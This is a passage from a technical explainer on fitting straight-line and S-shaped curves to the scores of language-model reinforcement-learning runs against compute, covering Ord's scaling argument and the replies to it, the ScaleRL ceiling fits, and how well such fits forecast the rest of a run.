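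Meta does not report the GPU-hours or FLOPs per step, or name the held-out tasks. The compute used per step probably changed during training, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps may not be straight against GPU-hours. Meta penalised long reasoning during RL, and on some tests, including the AIME, Muse Spark's answers first grew longer, then became much shorter, then lengthened again.

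Microsoft AI built its RL recipe for "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps, according to its June 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1. The curves show pass@1 on public benchmarks. One specialist model was tested on the 2025 AIME and a hard set of contest programming problems, and another on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects. Microsoft searched its mathematics and programming training problems for exact copies of benchmark questions, near copies and questions with a similar meaning. So these scores, unlike Muse Spark's log-linear ones, come from problems that Microsoft tried to keep out of training. The captions don't give a fitted slope or the GPU-hours used.

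The mathematics and programming curve also combines several runs, because Microsoft restarted from a fresh model after a collapse or when a better pretrained model became available. The limit on answer length also rose sixteenfold. The slope therefore reflects the progress of the whole project, including more RL, better starting models and a higher length limit. A team that ran one model for longer might not get the same slope.

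Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same pattern in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He mentioned other companies' results on mathematics contests, where performance is "log-linear in how long we've trained it", and said Anthropic finds this across a wide variety of RL tasks.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Steady improvement along the trend line might be very expensive to sustain. Ord made this case in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) by comparing the slopes of the two panels of the o1 chart. Using 100 times as much inference compute raises the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80% (right panel), while using 100 times as much RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66% (left panel). Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope.

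If the slope for RL is half the slope for inference, RL needs twice the increase in log compute to produce the same gain. A gain that takes m times as much inference compute therefore takes m² times as much RL compute. Tripling inference compute gives about the same gain as a tenfold increase in RL compute, and a 100-fold increase in inference compute gives the same gain as a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

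The 10,000 figure is round. Read literally, the left panel shows a rise of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so gaining 60 points along a straight line would take about 4,300 times the compute. The o3 chart shows a rise of 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which gives about 7,400 times.

Ord supports the rule with charts of score against tokens used per answer. To match o3's score, o1 needs about three times as many tokens, and o3 had about ten times as much RL compute, which fits the rule. GPT-5 and o3 show a similar threefold gap on tests of programming and science. Ord notes that another tenfold increase in RL compute would fit the pattern, but GPT-5's RL compute isn't public, so this comparison is at best a consistency check.

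Ord then turns to pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. Two earlier estimates equate a 100-fold increase in training compute with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ord squares 1,000 to conclude that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation.

Until then, scaling up RL added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. Ord assumes that o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3's used 10%, so a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5 times. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, though a commenter on Ord's Effective Altruism Forum post objected that the chart has no numbers. Ord concluded that one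 more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". His revised version a month later allowed that 10 or 100 times as much RL might bring another jump or two.

Epoch AI's essay also estimated that RL compute, which was growing tenfold every few months, might catch up with the largest training budgets within about a year and then grow only about fourfold a year. At a slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, three tenfold increases in a year would add about 50 points on the AIME, while a fourfold increase would add about 10.

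### The replies

Ord had linked the shallow slope to an earlier argument that RL extracts very little information from each FLOP, since the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. In the LessWrong discussion of *How well does RL scale* (2025), a commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow. If RL needs k times as much compute as some other method at every stage, its formula is

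R = a + b ln(C/k) = (a − b ln k) + b ln C

The line moves down, or equivalently to the right, with no change in slope. The slope becomes shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Ord accepted this, and the two of them worked out a likely reason. In DeepSeek's R1 run, the average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises by b for each unit of ln(steps) therefore rises by only b/2 for each unit of ln C. More generally, if answer length grows as the k-th power of the step count, the slope shrinks by a factor of k + 1.

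This could explain a halved slope without any flaw in RL as a way of learning. If so, a team that keeps answers short should get a steeper line. The commenter still thought Ord had found a real effect, but a smaller one. Ord's estimates imply that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, while the commenter guessed one and a half to two times as many.

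Another commenter questioned the comparison of RL with inference. Extra thinking time helps a given model only up to some level, and RL can raise that level, so a model with more RL may solve problems that the older one would fail however long it thought. Comparing slopes in the middle of the range leaves this out. Ord replied that RL does make much longer reasoning useful, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, and that most of the benefit comes from that longer reasoning. The developer pays for RL once, but someone pays for the longer reasoning every time the model answers.

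Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenged Ord's slope estimates most directly. Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts without axis labels, and outsiders don't know the details that tend to affect such trends. The slope also depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that a better recipe had more than twice the slope of a common one, although their experiments were at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute while RL was a tiny part of its costs.

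That objection seriously weakens Ord's estimates, because the slope is in the exponent of the compute calculation. If better recipes doubled the RL slope, his 10,000 would fall to its square root, 100, the same as for inference, and his million would fall to 1,000. Even a small misreading of the slope matters. If it is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 16.5, gaining 60 points takes 10,000 times as much compute instead of 4,300.

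Epoch AI also doubts that expensive reasoning will stay that way. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. That December, another OpenAI model used 5 million to get about the same score. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

The 2026 curves from Meta and Microsoft show that other companies can keep RL improving over long runs. They don't settle the argument about slopes, because neither company reports the compute figures needed to calculate points per doubling. Ord also expected AI progress to slow as extra compute became less affordable, though he called this secondary to his claim about compute. That slowdown had not appeared by 2026, when most of Epoch AI's measures pointed to a speed-up. Faster overall progress is compatible with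 a shallow RL slope if better algorithms or pretraining compensated for it. The inference from one company's early slope to a limit on the whole field now looks like the weakest part of the argument.

### Where the line stops working

The line is undefined at zero compute and gives wrong predictions at low compute. For the invented run, it predicts a score of 0% at 1 GPU-hour and −10% at 0.1 GPU-hours. The o1 line has the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 AIME. If o1's RL began from a model that scored about the same, the line falls below the starting score at roughly 1/19 of the lowest compute on the chart, so the true curve must be flatter there. Adding a constant to C before taking the logarithm fixes this, but the slope then depends on the constant chosen.

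At high compute, the line eventually passes 100%. For the invented run, this happens at 10 billion GPU-hours, or about 11 years on 100,000 processors, which is too far away to matter in practice. The o3 line, starting from 88% and rising 15.5 points per tenfold increase, reaches 100% with only six times more compute. The finished MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, leaving three points for further improvement. A real curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%, and S-shaped fits include this flattening.

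Even in the middle, the slope depends on which checkpoints go into the fit. Here is another invented run, with scores that start slowly, speed up and slow down again:

| GPU-hours | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 22% | 26% | 32% | 38% | 42% | 44% |

Least squares gives a slope of 4.4 points per doubling for all seven checkpoints, but 6 for the middle three and 3 for the last three. Extended to 102,400 GPU-hours, the three lines predict 63%, 74% and 56%. Each line fits its own points closely, and a team that stopped at 1,600 GPU-hours would have had little warning of the slowdown.

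The same problem affects Ord's comparison, because the RL slope comes from scores between 33% and 66% and the inference slope from scores between 20% and 80%. Ord assumes that both lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at its centre. If the RL points lie on a symmetrical S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, going from 20% to 80% takes about 11,000 times the compute, compared with 4,300 times if the straight line continues. The 11,000 is close to Ord's round figure of 10,000, but it depends on a ceiling of 100%, and the o1 chart doesn't extend far enough to confirm that.

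## Fits that level off, and the ScaleRL study

Many RL runs stop improving long before their pass rate reaches 100%, partly because RL learns from differences between attempts. If a model fails a problem on every attempt, or solves it on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. A formula for the whole run therefore needs a ceiling, and the fit has to estimate it, since nobody knows beforehand whether a run will level off at 60% or at 95%.

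### The S-shaped formula

Khatri and colleagues model the pass rate as an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, and several later RL studies have borrowed their formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start of RL. A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R₀ is all the improvement that the run can ever deliver if the formula holds. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of that improvement, and B sets how abruptly the rise happens. Rearranging the formula makes B easier to understand:

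(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the number of points gained so far divided by the number still to come. This ratio is 1 at Cmid, and each doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^B.

Khatri and colleagues call their preferred training recipe ScaleRL. For its standard run they report A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and Cmid = 2,542 GPU-hours, with scores as fractions, so 0.610 means 61%. Calculating points on the curve also requires a starting score, and 0.30 will do as an illustration. At 8,000 GPU-hours, Cmid/C is 0.318, and 0.318^1.92 is 0.111, so the score is 0.30 + 0.31/1.111, or 57.9%. Other points follow in the same way:

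| GPU-hours | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 31.3% | 34.4% | 42.0% | 51.8% | 57.9% | 60.1% | 60.8% |

Successive doublings of GPU-hours add about 3, 8, 10, 6, 2 and less than 1 point. Between 1,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, the average gain is about 8 points per doubling, and that part of the curve could be mistaken for a straight line.

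The parameters invite two misreadings, both of which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns against. B is not the slope of the curve. If q is the share of the total gain that the run has already made, the slope against ln C is

(A − R₀) × B × q(1 − q)

so it depends on the ceiling and on the stage of the run as well as on B. And Cmid is not the point where the curve starts to level off noticeably. At Cmid, q is one half and the slope is at its greatest, which in the example is about 10 points per doubling.

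A task with a lower Cmid can still take longer to make most of its gain if its B is also lower. In one ScaleRL run, Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together and fitted a curve to each. Programming reached half its gain sooner (a Cmid of 1,675 GPU-hours, against 2,896 for mathematics), but its B was lower (1.09 against 2.05). A curve reaches 90% of its gain at Cmid × 9^(1/B), which is about 12,600 GPU-hours for programming and 8,500 for mathematics.

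### How the study worked

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of its experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. A typical run used 80 processors, 64 to write answers and 16 to update the model. Each step covered 48 problems with 16 answers each. The scores for the curves came from testing the model on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps.

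Fitting A, B and Cmid together proved difficult, so Khatri and colleagues used a grid search. They tried 71 values of the ceiling A, from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and paired each with 100 values of Cmid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of the 7,100 combinations, a program found the best B, and they kept the combination with the smallest total squared error.

The fits normally leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about one pass through the training problems. During this period the score climbs quickly and almost linearly, unlike an S-curve, which starts flat, and less stable recipes often stall early or depart from the trend. The left end of the table above therefore describes the formula better than a real run. The exact cutoff was a judgement call, because a later one left too few scores to fit and an earlier one often let in noise.

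Khatri and colleagues first tested individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, with longer runs for choices that proved stable. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL, which contains no new methods. Next they switched each choice back to its old version, one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, and they did the longest run last.

### Predicting the second half of a run

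The main test used the 8-billion-parameter model with batches of 2,048 answers per step instead of 768. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. They then trained for the remaining 50,000, and the new scores followed the extended curve closely.

The fit to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 0.645 and B = 1.70. A fit to the whole run, including the early part that the study's fits usually exclude, gave a ceiling of 0.655 and B = 1.56. The ceiling estimate moved by one point when the compute doubled, which is a good result, but the run had little left to gain by then. With the illustrative starting score of 0.30, the curve rises from 62.1% at 50,000 GPU-hours to 63.7% at 100,000, so a prediction of no further change would have been wrong by less than two points.

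The predictions also held up in two other tests that left more room for error. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, the fit used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the score up to 45,000, nearly three times as far. For the 16,000-hour runs, the fits used the first 8,000 to predict the rest.

The long run also gave Khatri and colleagues a way to compare the S-shaped curve with a power law, the usual choice in pretraining:

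R(C) = A − D/C^B

Here D is a constant, and the distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor with each doubling of compute. Both formulas have three numbers to fit, if R₀ is fixed at the measured starting score. They gave very different ceilings:

| Scores used in the fit | Power law | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 | 0.645 |

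A ceiling of 1.0 would mean the model eventually solves every problem, but the real run was flattening out near 0.65. The power law found the right ceiling only when the fit used just the late part of training, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. That makes it poor for forecasting, since a team wants the forecast before running that part.

The two formulas nearly coincide at high compute. When C is much larger than Cmid, the S-shaped curve is approximately

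R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀)(Cmid/C)^B

which is a power law with D = (A − R₀) × Cmid^B. They differ earlier on. In a power law, each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, right from the start. In the long run, where the fitted Cmid was 10,909 GPU-hours, the gains per doubling were still growing at 5,000 GPU-hours. A power law can only accommodate such scores by becoming almost straight, and that pushes its ceiling far up.

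The comparison slightly favours the S-shaped curve because the grid search for the ceiling stopped at 0.80 and could not return 1.0. But the best value was well inside the grid, so the limit probably made no difference.

Power laws still have defenders. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. (This is a different Tan from the one who trained a model to write Dafny programs.) They fitted the error rate, 1 − R, instead of the pass rate:

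log(1 − R) = −k log C + E

The constants k and E depend on model size. The formula matched the scores with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect match) for both Qwen2.5 and a second model family, Llama 3. Scores from early training steps also predicted later scores.

This is the same power law with the ceiling fixed at 100%. The good fit doesn't show that the models would reach 100%, because they were still far below it. The 72-billion-parameter model peaked at about 59% on the held-out problems. If k is 0.1, halving the error rate takes about 1,000 times the compute, so a lower ceiling could go unnoticed for a very long time. Tan and colleagues describe the constant efficiency as a feature of the rapid ascent. Several formulas can fit that part of the curve equally well.

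### Higher ceilings and faster runs

Khatri and colleagues cared more about choosing between recipes than predicting one recipe's final score. A higher ceiling, A, helps at any large budget, while a higher B or lower Cmid only gets the model to the same ceiling sooner. In slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

The largest single effect in the ScaleRL study came from computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. During training, one program generates the answers and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training method uses the ratio of these probabilities to set each token's weight, so small rounding errors can distort the update. The 32-bit calculations reduced the mismatch between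 the two programs.

The loss function, the rule that turns rewards into updates, also affected the ceiling. DAPO, a popular loss function, drops a token from the update once its probability moves past a limit. Khatri and colleagues got a ceiling of 0.530 with this limit at 0.26 and 0.480 with it at 0.27. CISPO, a newer loss function, keeps such tokens in the update but caps their weight. It reached a higher ceiling than DAPO, and its results barely changed when that cap went from 4 to 8.

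Other choices mainly affected speed, such as how the loss was averaged over answers and the scheduling method that left processors idle less often. However, the paper doesn't classify every choice consistently. An appendix lists the scheduling method among the few choices that shift the ceiling. Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time is described once as a way to raise the ceiling and elsewhere as a way to save compute.

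In the 16,000-hour runs, Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and put back the old precision or the old loss function, and the ceiling stayed within 0.02 of where it had been. The precision fix had raised the ceiling by nine points in the early recipe, but it made almost no difference in the final one, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model (Scout still did better with the fix). The runs differed mostly in speed. To compare speeds, they fixed A at the average over all the runs and fitted the curves again, which gave B = 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. At those values, getting from half the gain to 90% takes 3.0 and 3.5 times the compute, respectively. So the ceiling seems to depend on the whole recipe, and an ingredient that raises it in one recipe may have no effect in another. Khatri and colleagues kept the apparently redundant ingredients because they made training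 more stable.

Some changes slow a run down and raise its ceiling at the same time. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also moved Cmid from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. Larger batches had almost the same effect. The published parameters, again with a starting score of 0.30, show how long a team might have to wait for the benefit:

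| GPU-hours | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 768 answers | 57.9% | 60.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Batches of 2,048 answers | 42.8% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 62.9% |

The smaller batches lead by 15 points at 8,000 GPU-hours and by 7 at 16,000, and the curves cross at around 38,000. Fitting is meant to predict such a crossing, but the 100,000-hour test doesn't show how early it can, because on these numbers the larger batches were already ahead at 50,000 GPU-hours, where the fitted part of the run ended.

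### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

To see how much the ceiling varies by chance, Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times with the same settings. The fitted values of A varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. The effects of precision, answer length and larger batches all exceed this margin. The number of attempts per problem in training had a smaller, less certain effect. With 8 attempts instead of 16, the ceiling was 0.025 lower, at 0.585, but they describe the curves for different numbers of attempts as essentially unchanged.

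Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and these three used a stable recipe. The early comparisons had much less data. At about 1.5 GPU-hours per step, excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours leaves a 4,000-hour run with only about 16 scores. If its curve resembles ScaleRL's, the run has made about 70% of its gain, so the ceiling is still nine points above any score the team has measured. A two-point margin is probably too narrow for such a run.

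The formula also assumes that training stays stable, because its S-shaped curve only rises and cannot represent a collapse. A team therefore has to watch for instability by other means. Many of the recipes in the study became unstable, usually after a rise in truncated answers, those that hit the length limit before finishing. With batches of 768, a run typically broke down once 10–15% of answers were truncated, and its score fell without recovering. The starting recipe failed this way after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000. ScaleRL kept truncations below 5% for more than 90% of training.

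Later researchers have had to work around this. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the S-shaped formula for most runs, but for unstable ones it takes the highest score before the collapse as the ceiling. That is a sensible stopgap, although "ceiling" then refers to a forecast in some runs and a score the model achieved in others.

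The formula describes one model on one set of training data. Most of the evidence comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and a single collection of mathematics problems, so the forecasts mainly covered more problems of the same kind. The runs with Scout and with programming suggest that the curve keeps its shape but its fitted values change. Scout had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

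In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called the study the first definitive paper on the subject, while making a fairly modest claim for its curves. Pretraining scaling laws tell a developer how to configure a huge run that nobody can try out first. The RL curves, in his view, mostly help a developer decide which algorithm deserves a longer run, and they say less about anything fundamental in the models. He also pointed out that the study offers no guidance on choosing training data or a base model. (Lambert writes that the fits used a quarter of the compute to predict the rest. In most of the tests it was half, and for Scout about a third.)

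Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since partly filled the gap about base models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small language models on human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. They fitted the S-shaped formula to ten runs of a 20-million-parameter model. The runs used the same RL method but differed in how much pretraining the model had received. Their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. Models that had become better at predicting moves during pretraining tended to have higher ceilings, and a linear fit to pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. So when two companies' runs level off at different heights, the cause may be differences in pretraining.

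Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for this smallest model, because only its runs lasted long enough to flatten. They estimate that the larger models would have needed about ten times as much RL compute per run. They fitted the larger models' scores with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Without scores from the flattening part of the curve, many combinations of A, B and Cmid fit about equally well, and the fit can return a precise-looking ceiling that the data barely support.

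One way to check a fit with little computation is to remove some of the scores and fit again. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the formula to a system that learns to prove theorems. The score is the share of training problems the system has solved at least once so far. The fitted ceiling varied by 1.1% when the study dropped up to 30% of the scores from the end of the run, or a random half of all the scores. The study therefore treats differences between methods smaller than this with caution, and it uses fitted ceilings to supplement long runs.

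## Straight line or S-shaped curve: how the fits predict the rest of a run

A straight line and an S-shaped curve give very different forecasts for the end of a run, because the line keeps rising while the S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling. Over the middle of a run the two are almost identical, so a developer often can't tell which one applies until most of the compute has been used.

### The line inside the curve

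It helps to rewrite the S-shaped formula with a new variable, u = B ln(C/Cmid). This is zero at the midpoint, negative before it and positive after it. The share of the total gain that the run has made is then

q = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

and the score is R₀ + (A − R₀)q. Near the midpoint, q is approximately

1/2 + u/4 − u³/48

Dropping the last term leaves a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R ≈ (R₀ + A)/2 + (A − R₀)(B/4) ln(C/Cmid)

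Its slope per unit of ln C is (A − R₀)B/4. This line is the tangent to the curve at its midpoint. It is an unusually good approximation because the curve switches from bending upwards to bending downwards there, so the expansion has no u² term. When compute is e^(1/B) times Cmid (u = 1), the S-shaped curve has reached 73.1% of its total gain and the tangent 75.0%, a difference of about 2% of the total gain. The error is the same size at Cmid divided by e^(1/B).

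For the standard ScaleRL run, with B = 1.92, Cmid = 2,542 GPU-hours and the illustrative starting score of 30%, this range is about 1,500 to 4,300 GPU-hours. There, the tangent stays within 0.6 points of the S-shaped curve. The tangent reaches the 61% ceiling at 7,200 GPU-hours, when the S-shaped curve is still at 57.3%.

A fitted line can do better than the tangent because it can cut across the curve. Between u = −2 and u = 2, as the run goes from 12% to 88% of its total gain, the best line is never off by more than 3% of that gain. In the ScaleRL example, this range covers an eightfold increase in compute, and the error stays below 0.9 points. That error would go unnoticed on the AIME, where variation between attempts alone gives each score an error of about 1.3 points.

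Shen and colleagues used the same kind of expansion to justify fitting lines to their chess runs, but expanded around a chosen level of compute instead of the midpoint. The slope of such a line is small near both the starting score and the ceiling, so a strong model can appear to learn slowly. On the easiest chess puzzles, the larger models were already close to saturation and their fitted slopes were low, so Shen and colleagues measured slopes on harder puzzles.

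### A theory that produces both shapes

The expansion shows that a line can approximate an S-shaped curve, but it doesn't explain why RL should follow either one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, derives both shapes from a simplified model of RL.

In this model, an AI first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then uses it to write an answer. Some strategies are valid for a given problem and others are not. Let p be the probability of picking a valid one. Under the theorem's assumptions, and with a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model, p grows at the rate

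dp/dt = k[p(1 − p)]²

where t is training time and k is a constant. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice for different reasons. One is the shortage of differences between attempts when nearly all of them fail or succeed. The other is that a given change in the model's internal scores for the strategies moves p less when p is close to 0 or 1.

Solving the equation gives a concrete curve. Suppose p starts at 10% and reaches 50% after 100 hours of training:

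| Hours | 51 | 73 | 100 | 127 | 200 | 287 | 915 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a valid strategy | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

On a logarithmic time axis this is an S-shaped curve, though not exactly the one that Khatri and colleagues fit. The theorem shows that, over a short interval in which p moves from a to b, both their formula and a straight line can match the benchmark score with an error at most proportional to (b − a)². It therefore gives no reason to prefer either shape.

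The assumptions are strong. There is only one training problem. After some initial period, the model has finished learning to carry out the strategies, all the valid ones work equally well, and only the choice between strategies still changes. Probability is spread evenly among the valid strategies, and evenly among the invalid ones. Training must help on the test problems, and only by changing which strategy the model picks. Training time stands in for compute, which ignores the extra compute used as answers grow longer.

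Even under these simplifying assumptions, the error isn't always negligible. The paper's main text puts the error bounds below 1% for intervals up to 30 points wide. But in an appendix example where p goes from 65% to 95%, the bound is 4.9 points for the S-shaped curve and 1.75 points for the line.

For forecasting, the larger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that some curve of each shape fits a given stretch of training. A curve fitted to one stretch may not match the next, and the run may not end up at the ceiling in the formula, so an experiment is needed to find out how well the fits predict the rest of a run.

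### Two runs continued past the fit

The Berkeley team trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in two separate RL runs. One used 48,000 math problems, and the other used the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each step covered 512 problems, with 16 answers per problem.

The team tested checkpoints on five public benchmarks: MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, and ACPBench for planning. These are harder to forecast than the held-out sets in most earlier studies, which came from the same collection as the training problems. For each benchmark, the team fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the scores up to step 200, measuring compute in cumulative GPU-hours. It then continued both runs to step 350, which brought their compute to nearly twice the amount used by step 200.

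Both shapes fitted the first 200 steps closely. R², the share of the variation in scores that a fit accounts for, was above 0.99 for the benchmark average and between 0.845 and 0.987 for individual benchmarks.

After step 200, the mathematics-only run followed the straight line more closely, while the run with programming problems levelled off. For that run, the S-shaped curve better predicted MATH500, the AIME, ACPBench and the overall average, and the line overestimated results by a growing margin. Forecasts were generally reliable for the mathematics benchmarks but less so for programming and planning. Individual benchmarks deviated further from their forecasts than the average did.

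One run per mixture isn't enough to show whether the programming problems caused the levelling off. The mixed run had scored higher on all three mathematics benchmarks by step 200 (46.2% against 33.1% on the 2024 AIME), so it may have been further along its curve.

### One set of scores, two forecasts

The 2024 AIME scores from the mixed run show how little the early data said about what came next. The model scored 14.3% before RL. The fitted line passes through that score at 160 GPU-hours and rises by 9.52 points per unit of ln C, or 6.6 points per doubling:

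R = 14.3 + 9.52 ln(C/160)

The S-shaped fit has a ceiling of 46.6%, B = 1.56 and a midpoint of 830 GPU-hours. The two formulas give these scores:

| GPU-hours | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 25.1% | 31.7% | 38.3% | 44.9% | 51.5% | 58.1% | 71.3% |
| S-shaped curve | 24.4% | 32.8% | 40.1% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 46.3% | 46.6% |

At the first four points, the formulas never differ by more than two points. At 8,000 GPU-hours they are almost six points apart, and the gap goes on widening. The line reaches 100% at about 1.3 million GPU-hours:

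160 × e^(85.7/9.52) ≈ 1.3 million

The S-shaped curve never rises above 46.6%, but its R² is only slightly higher than the line's, at 0.987 compared with 0.981. A developer who chose between the two fits by R² would be relying on a difference of 0.006 to decide whether the model could ever solve more than half the problems.

R² can't show which shape better predicts the rest of a run, because it only measures errors at checkpoints already used in the fit, and the two shapes are nearly the same over that range. The S-shaped curve also has three adjustable numbers while the line has two, so it can more easily fit random bumps in the scores.

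In these two runs, R² was a poor guide to which fit would better predict the rest of the run. In the mathematics-only run, the S-shaped curve had the higher R² on four of the five benchmarks, but later results followed the straight line. In the mixed run, the line had the higher R² on ACPBench (0.934 against 0.926), but the S-shaped curve gave the better forecast.

### When the scores do not determine a ceiling

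The LiveCodeBench fits have a different problem. In the mixed run, the score rose from 29.4% to only 36.7% in 200 steps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gives two S-shaped fits to these scores, one against GPU-hours and one against training steps:

| Measure of compute | Ceiling | Midpoint | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 48.5% | 8,930 GPU-hours | 0.873 |
| Steps | 38.0% | 57 steps | 0.961 |

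The first fit implies that the model hasn't reached its midpoint and still has almost 12 points to gain. The second implies that it passed its midpoint in the first third of the run and has about one point left.

If the logarithm of GPU-hours were an exactly linear function of the logarithm of steps, switching units would change B and the midpoint but not the ceiling. In these runs, the relationship is only approximately linear. That small departure moved the best-fitting ceiling by ten points, which shows that the scores barely constrain the ceiling.

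The mathematics-only run is a more extreme case. Its LiveCodeBench ceiling came out at 100%, the highest value that the fit allowed, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. The run had used a few thousand. When compute is far below the midpoint, the S-shaped formula is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/Cmid)^B

In this form, A and Cmid only matter in combination. With the fitted B of 0.39, doubling the total gain and multiplying the midpoint by 2^(1/0.39), or about 6, would hardly change the early part of the curve. Even a careful fit can't separate the two numbers until the run gets closer to its midpoint.

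### Evidence from other models and games

Tan and colleagues call the power law that they used to forecast runs from their early steps log-linear, but the straight line appears when both error and compute are on logarithmic axes. Plotted as a score, it bends gently. Their fit for Qwen2.5 base models gives the exponent k as

k(N) = 0.135/(1 + 13.1/N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This comes to 0.047 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.114 for the one with 72 billion. With k at 0.114, each doubling of compute cuts the error rate by 7.6%, so a model that fails 44% of problems would gain 3.3 points from the next doubling, 3.1 from the one after and 2.9 from the third. Over a few doublings, this is hard to distinguish from a straight line.

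An appendix to the same paper fits an S-shaped curve against the amount of training data. Tan and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 30% of the training steps for each of five models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. R² was 0.995 in every case, and the curves closely matched the remaining 70%. So a formula whose error falls towards zero and one whose error stops at a floor both make good short-range forecasts, but these runs were too short to show which is right in the long run.

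Tan and colleagues also used fits to models with up to 32 billion parameters to estimate k for the 72-billion-parameter model. The estimate was close to the measured value. Predicting a new model's run is harder than predicting the rest of a run that has already started, because there are no early scores to go on.

Shen and colleagues tested this for chess. They fitted one law to 36 RL runs, each from a different pretrained model, to predict a run's line from the model's size and pretraining. To check the law, they left out one run at a time, refitted it to the other 35 and predicted the missing run. The typical error was 1.9 points, or 1.0 if they used the model's measured pretraining loss instead of an estimate.

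Leaving out all the runs of one size was a harder test. The error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, the only one that required extrapolating upwards.

R² was misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. Its median over the 36 predicted runs was −0.86 in the version with estimated pretraining loss, so guessing each run's average score would usually have done better. Some runs were almost flat, so an error of two or three points was large compared with the variation in their scores. The error in points is more informative for a forecast.

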